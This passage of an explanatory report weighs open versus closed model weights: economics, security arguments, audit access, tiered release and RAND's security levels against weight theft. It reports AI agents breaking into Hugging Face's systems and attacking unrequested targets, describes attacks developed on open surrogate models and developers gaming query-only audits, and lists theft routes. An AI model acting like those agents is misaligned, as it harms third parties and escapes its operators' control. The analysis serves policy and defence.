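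The uncertainty about copyright matters most to owners who want to publish their parameters with conditions attached. Many open-weight licences forbid certain uses or require large companies to ask permission. If the parameters have no copyright, such a licence may work only as a contract, which binds the people who accepted it. Someone who got the file from a third party could claim they never agreed to the licence.

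### What an owner can gain by publishing

The worked example assumes that the developer's only product is access to the model. Other companies sell something that becomes more useful when good models are cheap. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who says Nvidia can offer powerful open models at low cost because its main aim is to sell more chips. Similarly, a cloud company can make money by renting out the computers that run the model. Publishing would make sense for the developer in the example if it added more than $1.1 billion in profit from chips, cloud services or anything else.

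Publishing also attracts users. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a developer survey in which 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. People who get used to a model write tools for it, find its faults and recommend it at work, all for free. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, also reports that developers put open models into production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. It blames the tools for running open models rather than the models themselves.

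Some customers want control more than the best model. With their own copy of a model, they can keep confidential data on their own machines, retrain the model for an unusual task and go on using it if the developer closes down or changes its terms. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. The owner of a closed model can lose business by retaining customers' data, and Mowshowitz includes data retention among the problems that Anthropic's Fable model had in the third quarter.

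A developer whose models trail the competition has the least to lose by publishing their parameters. Few customers will pay a premium for the fourth-best closed model, but a free model of the same quality may become the most popular in its class. Chen describes how Moonshot AI took this approach with Kimi K3, launching it in July 2026 and publishing the parameters less than two weeks later. Very few companies can afford the computers to run K3, so Moonshot asked cloud providers for up to 30% of their revenue from it. By 18 September, Amazon was offering its customers K3 alongside Claude.

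The result changes if the developer takes a share of other hosts' revenue. In the worked example, a host that hands over 30% needs to charge at least $0.57 per million tokens to cover its running cost of $0.40. If everyone charges $0.60, the developer earns $20 million a month from its own customers and $18 million from the other hosts, or $380 million in ten months. A leader who spent $600 million on training still loses money, but a follower who spent $300 million, perhaps because others had already shown what works, makes a profit of $80 million. The follower has to get the hosts to pay, though, and uncertain copyright makes that harder.

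### Meta and OpenAI change course

Meta weighed the commercial reasons for secrecy differently as its position changed. It offered the first Llama models only to researchers who applied, but somebody leaked the parameters within about a week. From Llama 2 onwards, Meta let almost anyone download and use the parameters, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission.

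| Model | Date | What happened to the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | Published in stages over nine months |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | June 2020 | Kept closed |
| Llama (Meta) | February 2023 | Offered to approved researchers, then leaked |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Kept closed |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | Published in three sizes |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | July 2024 | Published, including the largest size |
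| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Scout and Maverick published; the larger Behemoth only previewed |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Published in two sizes |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | Kept closed at launch |

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained why the company published Llama in an open letter in July 2024. He wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so publishing Llama didn't undercut its revenue as it would a closed provider's. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system in the way Meta's apps already depended on Apple's phones. Both arguments reflect Meta's position as a company that makes its money from advertising and needs good models for its own products.

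A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. By then developers had received Llama 4 poorly, and Meta was spending heavily on a new AI laboratory. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, was available only through Meta's own services at launch. Meta now had both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy, because a stronger model could do more harm if misused and was worth more to Meta if nobody else could run it.

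OpenAI moved partly in the opposite direction. Early in 2025, days after DeepSeek published its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August it published two gpt-oss models under a permissive licence. Two days later it launched GPT-5, its strongest model, but kept the parameters secret. This let OpenAI compete for users who wanted their own copy of a model without giving away the product that earned most of its money.

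Companies can quickly change direction again. In his introduction to the September 2026 edition, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that "a major US lab returned to open weights" during the previous six weeks, but he did not name the lab there.

### How long the lead lasts

Once someone publishes a model as good as the owner's, secrecy no longer protects much income from that model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. The gap is 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Mozilla calculated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

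Other tests show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on those whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model will do on a customer's own work.

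These differences matter a lot to the developer in the worked example. Suppose it earns $120 million a month until an equally good open model appears, and $10 million a month after that.

| Months until an open model catches up | Source of the lag | Margin over ten months | Result after training costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Epoch AI's earlier estimate | $430 million | $170 million loss |
| 4 | Epoch AI's 2026 average | $540 million | $60 million loss |
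| 7 | Furniture assembly | $870 million | $270 million profit |
| 9 | Middle of the range for private benchmarks | $1,090 million | $490 million profit |

Each month of lead is worth $110 million. The break-even point of about four and a half months is based on invented costs, so it isn't an estimate for any real company. But if a developer spends heavily and expects to be ahead for only a few months, a small error in its estimate of the lead can turn a profit into a loss.

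In practice, some customers stay with a closed model for a while after an open one catches up. Chen notes that a large company must repeat its security checks and rewrite its working procedures before switching. Of the US businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp, 43.8% were still paying Anthropic in autumn 2026 and 39.8% were paying OpenAI, although developers on OpenRouter had already moved their spending.

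However, a cheaper model can take customers before it performs as well as the leader. In Mozilla's comparison from September 2026, the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. In a separate comparison, an open model scored two points below Fable 5 at 30% of the price. These are list prices per token. The actual difference in cost could be larger or smaller, because large customers often negotiate discounts and one model may use many more tokens than another on the same task.

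Secrecy doesn't account for the whole premium on closed models. Mozilla found that closed models were still well ahead of open ones at professional work and at finding facts in very long documents. Their providers also include security certifications and privacy guarantees that open models usually lack. An owner could sell these even if the parameters were public, much as software companies sell support for free programs.

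Keeping parameters secret has not stopped competitors from repeatedly coming within a few months of the leaders, partly through distillation and partly through their own research. For the best model of the day, those months may be worth billions. But once open competitors have overtaken a model, its owner has little income from it left to protect, and some owners then publish the parameters. Elon Musk's company xAI did this in August 2025 with Grok 2.5, which Musk described as its best model of the previous year. However, publishing even an old model's parameters may reveal methods that the owner still uses, or give attackers a surrogate for the model's successor.

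### What an owner should ask

An owner can get most of the way to a decision with seven questions.

1. What does the company sell? If it sells access to the model, publishing gives away the product. If it sells chips, cloud services or advertising, publishing may help it to sell more.
2. How far ahead is the model on the work that customers pay for? The owner should measure this with private tests, since public ones tend to make competitors look closer than they are.
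3. How many months of sales would recover the training cost? If the answer is longer than the lead, the plan is in trouble even with perfect secrecy.
4. What would customers still pay for if they could download the model? Many can't run a large model themselves, and others want support or somebody to hold responsible.
5. Could the owner make other hosts pay? This depends on the licence, and on whether the large hosts would rather pay than risk a dispute over copyright.
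6. What else would the parameters give away? They might speed up a competitor's research, reveal unpublished methods or help people to attack the next model.
7. What would waiting cost? An owner can publish a secret model later but can't recall a published one. While it waits, however, developers may build their tools around somebody else's model.

One company can reach different answers, as OpenAI did in August 2025. These answers also leave out the interests of everyone except the owner. An industry letter of July 2026, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), argues that relying on a few closed models weakens competition. That harms customers, but owners have little reason to take the harm into account.

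### Telling a commercial motive from a safety motive

Owners of closed models often cite both safety and competition, and both reasons can be sincere. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its most capable models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, and concedes that its safeguards are "incomplete", as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports. Those risks and the income from selling access are both reasons not to publish the parameters. An outsider can't tell from the secrecy alone which reason was decisive.

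Cases in which the two motives would lead to different decisions are more informative. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake text, then published the whole model after seeing little evidence of misuse. Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity, but it had no product based on GPT-2 to protect, so lost sales can't explain the delay. By contrast, if a company keeps a harmless model secret, such as one that transcribes speech, its reasons are almost certainly commercial.

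The other details an owner withholds also suggest its motives. Knowing what hardware OpenAI used to train GPT-4, for example, would be of little use to someone planning a crime but could help a competitor. Worry about misuse explains secrecy about the parameters, but competition better explains secrecy about details like this. Terms of service can reflect both motives. A rule against making weapons protects the public, while a rule against training competing models mainly protects sales, although an owner could argue that it also stops people from copying the model's abilities without its safeguards.

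The strongest evidence of a safety motive is money that the owner gives up, for example by delaying a profitable launch or refusing a large customer. Anthropic's prospectus offers mixed evidence. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's costly dispute with the Pentagon, which began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Mowshowitz, however, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't unilaterally slow its development and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

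An owner can profit from a restriction that is also wise, so knowing its motive doesn't settle whether its safety argument is correct. The motive does help predict what the owner will do when safety and profit favor different decisions. If the reason is safety, the owner should be willing to publish a model once tests show that it adds little to what criminals can already do, even if it loses sales by doing so. It should also keep a dangerous model closed when publishing would be profitable. An owner that wants outsiders to believe the safety reason can write down in advance which test results would change its decision, and let someone else run the tests.

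## Weighing the security arguments for closed and open parameters

In July 2026 a large part of the American technology industry signed a letter defending open-weight models. Anthropic declined to sign and published a reply. The two documents set out the main security arguments on each side.

### How the dispute began

The dispute began when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July. *China's Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3, Closing AI Gap with US Rivals* (2026) reports that the 2.8-trillion-parameter model took first place in a public ranking for web coding, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in other respects.

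Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that US officials considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List in 2025, which would have cut off US access without a licence. They also considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if those companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared slowing innovation blocked these plans, but K3 led officials to reconsider them. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising New York Times reporting, adds that officials discussed sanctions and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models.

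Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on 24 July with a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM and Hugging Face were among the first signers, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signers by 2 August. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon and SpaceX, but still not Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position on 27 July.

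### What the two sides claim

The signers concede that published parameters are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that publishing parameters lets many teams look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, as happened with open-source software. They also argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that if everybody relies on a few of them, a single failure affects everybody.

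In his reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the US has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its people. That could happen whether or not the government publishes the parameters, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its own army.

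His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways their developers didn't intend. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of this risk, because it is hard to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. But he sees no point in forbidding American companies to use them, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Besides limits on chip sales and on distillation, he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would have to be global, and he thinks China might agree to them because it also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

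Both sides oppose a ban and accept that publication is irreversible. They disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more when everyone has a capable model. The signers expect defenders to gain more, while Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to, and wants to settle the question with tests.

### When disclosure helps defenders

Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, but a Second World War slogan was that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reconciled the two by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and, separately, how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases, which he named after typical examples.

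| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

AI models could fall into any of the four categories. A model that transcribes speech is of little use to attackers. One that finds software flaws helps both the people who exploit them and the people who fix them. Amodei takes his example from biology. He worries that a model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. A model like that belongs with the military secrets. The signers take their example from cybersecurity, so each side may well be right about its own example but wrong to generalise from it.

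Swire also explained why secrecy so often fails in computing. A hidden defence works best the first time someone attacks it. If attackers can easily try repeatedly, they learn a little from each attempt until the defence is no longer secret, as happens with firewalls and mass-market software. Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, objected that Swire had confused looking for flaws in a program with attacking a machine that runs it. Aitel said that people normally look for flaws on their own copy, which they can run as often as they like, and only afterwards attack somebody else's machine. Aitel allowed a few exceptions, such as web applications, which run only on their owner's computers.

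A hosted AI model is one of these exceptions. The attacker has to practise on the owner's machines, where the owner can watch, limit the number of attempts and change the defence between them. Secrecy should therefore protect a hosted model better than it protects software that anyone can buy. The protection is weaker if the attacker can practise on a surrogate. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from attacks developed on open models.

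### Why AI may differ from software

Critics had made the signers' comparison with open-source software before the letter, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them noted that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

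Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine whether the comparison holds. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether attackers can use it. They ask the same about defenders, and also how many additional people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

Software does well on the last two. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Many harms from AI have no such remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which can't be patched. Software that detects AI-generated material is of limited help, because attackers can keep only the fakes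 that get past it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. But they wrote mainly about research in general and left out the economic and scientific benefits of openness, so their conclusion isn't enough on its own to justify keeping a model closed.

Their analysis also suggests that published parameters most help attackers who could use a model but couldn't have made it, especially those without the money for training. Some states could train their own models, so they would gain less. Amateurs may lack the skill or the computers to use a very large model, although they can rent access from someone who has both.

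Flaws inside a model are also hard to patch, in this case because the model's behaviour arises from billions of numbers at once, whereas a programmer can often trace a software bug to a few lines of code. Casper and colleagues note that developers usually respond to a failure found from outside by training the model further on the failed examples, which may leave the underlying problem in place or create new ones.

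Even if a repair were perfect, only people who wanted it would install it. Web browser users have good reason to install security updates because they are the potential victims, but someone who runs a model to write malware benefits from its flaws and will keep the old copy. The letter's argument from open-source software is therefore strongest for flaws that hurt a model's own users, such as a hidden backdoor or poor medical advice, and weakest for deliberate misuse.

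Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe open-weight models as having "no undo button". They add that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change.

### What control gives the owner

In 2026, the US government placed export controls on two advanced Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. Fable was offline for a time (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards (Zimmermann, 2026, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*). This sequence would have been impossible if Fable's parameters had been published. If the government had come to similar conclusions about Moonshot's K3 in August, Moonshot could have improved the version on its own servers but not the copies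 that other people had downloaded.

The same events support the signers' point about single points of failure. Masnick thinks the government panicked over nothing, but whether or not he is right, customers who had built products on Fable lost access to it. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept working. This independence has limits, because most organisations would have to rent a model as large as K3 from a cloud company, which could also cut them off. They could, however, move to another host.

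Monitoring protects the public only if the owner notices misuse and acts in time. By Anthropic's count, fraudulent accounts exchanged millions of messages with Claude during the distillation campaigns. Keeping parameters secret also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving while its owner or a customer is using it. In July 2026, AI agents built with OpenAI technology broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

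### Defenders who need their own copy

The break-in at Hugging Face also gives the signers their best recent evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. This meant submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own computers, which also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company.

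AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that such restrictions will drive customers to Chinese developers. Hugging Face draws a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The company makes money from open models and signed the letter, so it isn't neutral, but its statement about safeguards is a concession against its own interest.

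The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model without the usual restrictions, but not that everyone else does. A provider could check the identity of hospitals, banks and security companies in advance and relax the safeguards for them, which Swire's scheme would class as information sharing. But a small company may not have applied before it is attacked, and it may not want to send stolen passwords to an outside provider. An open-weight model solves both problems. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job without being the strongest model available, so the case supports publishing capable models more strongly than publishing the most capable ones.

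### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote in July that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The New York Times reported, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI and Anthropic cited national security when they pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

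This doesn't strictly contradict Amodei, who denied seeking to ban open-weight models as a category, but the difference is small in practice. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who sees "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. Restrictions on Chinese companies would therefore remove much of the open competition. Masnick goes further, arguing that Anthropic would ban whatever makes open models good. He regards distillation as a form of learning, not theft.

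Constantin (2026) observes that the three companies that did not sign at first were those with the most to gain from a crackdown. But the signers have interests too. Wider use of open models, for example, could increase sales of Nvidia's chips (Shepard, 2026). Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

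Swire's later work, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats security and competition as separate motives for secrecy. This suggests that a security argument should still make sense if a company with the opposite business made it. Amodei's claim that nobody can recall published parameters passes this check easily, since Nvidia and its fellow signers agree with it. His proposal to test all capable models by the same rules passes in principle, but would probably be harder on open developers. A closed model that does badly on the tests could still be sold with close monitoring, while an open model would have to be safe without monitoring. Anthropic would benefit from such rules, although the difference in risk is real.

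### Outside scrutiny as a cost of secrecy

Keeping parameters secret denies white-box access to independent researchers as well as attackers. Casper and colleagues found that, as far as was publicly known in January 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models had relied mainly on queries, and they give several reasons why queries are not enough.

An auditor who can only send queries can prove that a failure exists by finding an example, but can't show that there are no others. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. A thousand conversations in which it doesn't prove little about the next one. With access to the model's internal calculations, the auditor can test whether a second program can work out the user's political views from them. If it can't, that is much stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adjust its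 answers to those views.

White-box access also lets the auditor use gradients to search for harmful inputs, and fine-tune a copy of the model to check for hidden dangerous abilities. A query-only audit is easier to cheat, because a developer who learns the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Some faults can't be seen even in the parameters. Researchers discovered child-abuse material in widely used training datasets only because they could search the data. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access, which also covers methods, source code and the results of the developer's own tests. Most open-weight developers don't publish their training data either, so outsiders can examine their models thoroughly without learning how they came to behave as they do.

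*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and noting that it carries fewer risks than stronger access. Black-box tests also show how the system behaves in practice, which matters for a hosted chatbot because its filters don't appear in its parameters. A thorough audit would therefore test the finished service through queries and examine the model inside it separately.

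### Access for auditors without publication

An owner can give auditors most of these advantages without publishing anything. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection that the owner can combine.

- Remote access. Auditors write their tests on a mock version of the model, and the owner's computers run them on the real one. The auditors can use gradients or fine-tuning but can't copy the parameters. The owner still has to check what comes back, since some internal values would allow the auditors to reconstruct parameters.
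- A secure room at the owner's offices. Auditors get full access there and take nothing away. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
- Legal duties. Contracts and professional rules can bind auditors to secrecy and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

Casper and colleagues think these measures could reduce the risk of a leak to about the level that developers already accept from their own employees. Employees may even be the greater risk to trade secrets, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

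In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to a further step, embedded evaluators. A team from an outside organisation, such as the evaluation group METR, gets continuing access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

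Embedded evaluators can examine a model months before its release, and can also examine models that the company never releases. Publishing parameters lets outsiders examine a model only after its release. But a small team will miss things that thousands of independent researchers might find, and the public can't repeat the team's tests. Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators is also voluntary. Amodei wants governments to require other leading companies to use them too. A requirement would also make it harder for any company to dismiss evaluators whose findings it disliked.

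### How to decide

Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with more openness as evidence of safety accumulates. An owner can apply this by working through four points.

1. Capability. Find out what the model could help a skilled and determined person to do, with its safeguards removed, since somebody will remove them. If the worst result is minor, publish it.
2. Reversibility. Take the steps that can be undone first. Offer the model as a hosted service, then give auditors and selected defenders deeper access, and consider publication only after that.
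3. Who gains. Judge attackers and defenders separately for each dangerous ability. Ask whether a defence exists, how long it takes to build and whether it would reach the people who need it.
4. Alternatives. Compare the model with what attackers can already download, and ask whether defenders could get the same benefit from a weaker open model or from controlled access to this one.

Some simple arithmetic shows how the points interact. Suppose publishing a hosted model would bring the public an extra b dollars of benefit a month. There is a probability p that it has an undiscovered ability that would cause H dollars of harm once the parameters were public. If t months of testing would reveal this ability with probability d, and the owner would then keep the model closed, waiting is worthwhile when

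t × b < p × d × H

Suppose publishing a model would bring $50 million a month in benefits but carry a 2% chance of causing $20 billion in harm. Waiting six months to test it costs $300 million and prevents an expected $400 million × d in harm, where d is the chance that the tests find the problem, so waiting is worthwhile only if d is above 75%. If attackers can already download a comparable model, publishing this one might add only $5 billion of harm. The expected loss then falls to $100 million, and a six-month delay isn't worthwhile even with perfect tests, though a one-month delay would be if d were above 50%. These figures are invented, and in reality the harm, H, is very hard to estimate, especially for a pandemic.

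Developers can abuse the comparison with existing models to justify releasing their own. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude it altogether, along with the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to decide. This is a good rule for predicted releases, because every developer could use another's expected release to excuse its own. It is too strict when a comparable model is already public, since nobody can take that model back and attackers will use it whatever the owner of the new one decides.

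Here is how the procedure might treat three hypothetical models.

| | Speech transcriber | Model that finds software flaws | Model that could help to make a dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Little serious harm | Serious but mostly repairable harm | Possibly millions of deaths |
| **Who gains** | Ordinary users | Both sides, with defenders ahead if they get it first | Mostly attackers |
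| **Alternatives** | Many open models | Weaker open models, or early access for defenders | Controlled access for vetted scientists |
| **Decision** | Publish | Host it, let defenders use it to fix flaws, then reconsider | Keep it closed |

In August 2026, the White House framework described by Axios let companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release, and stated that nothing in it restricted open models once they were out. The review therefore concentrated on models that their owners could still correct or withdraw. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes instead that every model, including Chinese open-weight models, pass safety tests before entering the US market. That would influence developers who want American customers, but criminals could still download a model that failed after its parameters were public, so tests of open-weight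 models have to come before publication to be of much use.

For the two more dangerous models in the table, the decision to keep the parameters closed also assumes that nobody steals them.

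## Guarding parameters against theft, and what it costs

A threat model that assumes the attacker doesn't have the parameters relies on ordinary computer security. The parameters are a file on the owner's machines, and the assumption fails once somebody copies it, whether by guessing a password, bribing an engineer or stealing a disk.

Someone who steals a model's parameters gets the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a figure of $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running a model. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only computers and the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the parameter file. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the parameters, because many engineers need to know it and any of them can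 memorise it. An owner should therefore assume that an attacker is more likely to know the architecture than to have the parameters.

### Who might try, and how

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security companies and AI developers. It sorted attacks into five categories by the attacker's resources and defined a matching security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit of their resources | Some of what it requires |
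|---|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs, and hackers who try targets at random | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access controls, multi-factor login |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Parameters only on servers, outside security reviews |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Tightly restricted access, two independent layers of security |
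| **SL4** | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| **SL5** | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's parameters, in nine groups. Four would be familiar to any company's security staff: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, breaking access controls, and bypassing them, for example through a forgotten copy with weaker protection. The other five are attacks specific to AI (including learning parameters through queries), eavesdropping, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and bribing or blackmailing staff or getting an accomplice hired. Some methods are cheap; a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.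 The experts thought that eight of the 38 were probably open only to the two strongest categories of attacker.

Strong protection against one route of theft doesn't make up for a gap in another. A bribed technician can still steal the parameters from an owner who spends heavily on software security.

The levels rest mostly on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the measures for SL3 would already stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible for a model connected to the internet, and that the missing technology might take about five years to develop and deploy.

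### Where developers stand

Developers have since built on these levels. In its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. It adopted RAND's aims for each level but not the detailed list of measures. Anthropic introduced its own standard, ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It covers roughly the same attackers as SL3 but leaves out some sophisticated insiders. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force, a group trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt. It also observes that security teams at AI companies want better protection but try not to slow development.

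It is hard to tell which level any company has reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The speaker adds that nobody states this publicly. Developers have a reason to stay silent, since attackers could use a published level to judge how much effort they need. The most informative statement from a developer in 2026 came from Anthropic, which said in November that its security had not been good enough for its next model.

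### What the main protections cost

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about reducing the number of people with access to the parameters. Some insisted that parameters can't be secure unless that number falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable, since researchers who lose access may have to wait for a colleague to run their experiments. The owner can reduce the inconvenience with software that lets researchers run or fine-tune the model but not copy the file, but someone has to write that software and keep it simple enough to check thoroughly.

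Encryption costs little and makes a stolen disk unreadable without the key. But a computer normally has to decrypt the parameters to run the model, and an intruder who controls the computer can then read them from memory. Confidential computing addresses this with chips that keep the data in a protected area and release the key only to software they have verified. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, although the technology wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

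Hardening a machine means removing whatever an attacker could use, such as spare programs, ports and network connections. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Each removal also takes away something engineers found convenient. At SL5, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault, so customers may face a longer outage.

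### Limiting how fast data can leave

A large model is much slower to steal than a password because the file is so big. Suppose the parameters take up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, which is enough for 500 billion parameters at two bytes each. If the hardware lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold them, the theft takes

days = size of file / daily limit = 1,000 / 10 = 100

This gives the owner more than three months to notice the theft and stop it. However, the thief can often shorten the time.

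| Method | Data to move | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file through one connection | 1,000 GB | 10 GB a day | 100 days |
| Compressed file through one connection | 250 GB | 10 GB a day | 25 days |
| Compressed file through ten connections | 250 GB | 100 GB a day | 2.5 days |
| Full file on a portable drive | 1,000 GB | 1 GB a second | 17 minutes |

The compressed file stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which usually makes the model only slightly worse. An owner should therefore base the limit on the compressed size. The limit would have to be 2.5 gigabytes a day to keep the full 100 days. If the closed model is a fine-tuned version of a published one, the thief may need only the differences between the two, which can take up far less space.

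The limit must also leave room for customers' answers. The fictional developer in the worked example on training costs sold 200 trillion tokens a month. If a tenth of those are answers, at about four bytes per token, the service sends out 2.7 terabytes of text a day. That is larger than the parameter file, so a limit on the service as a whole would be useless.

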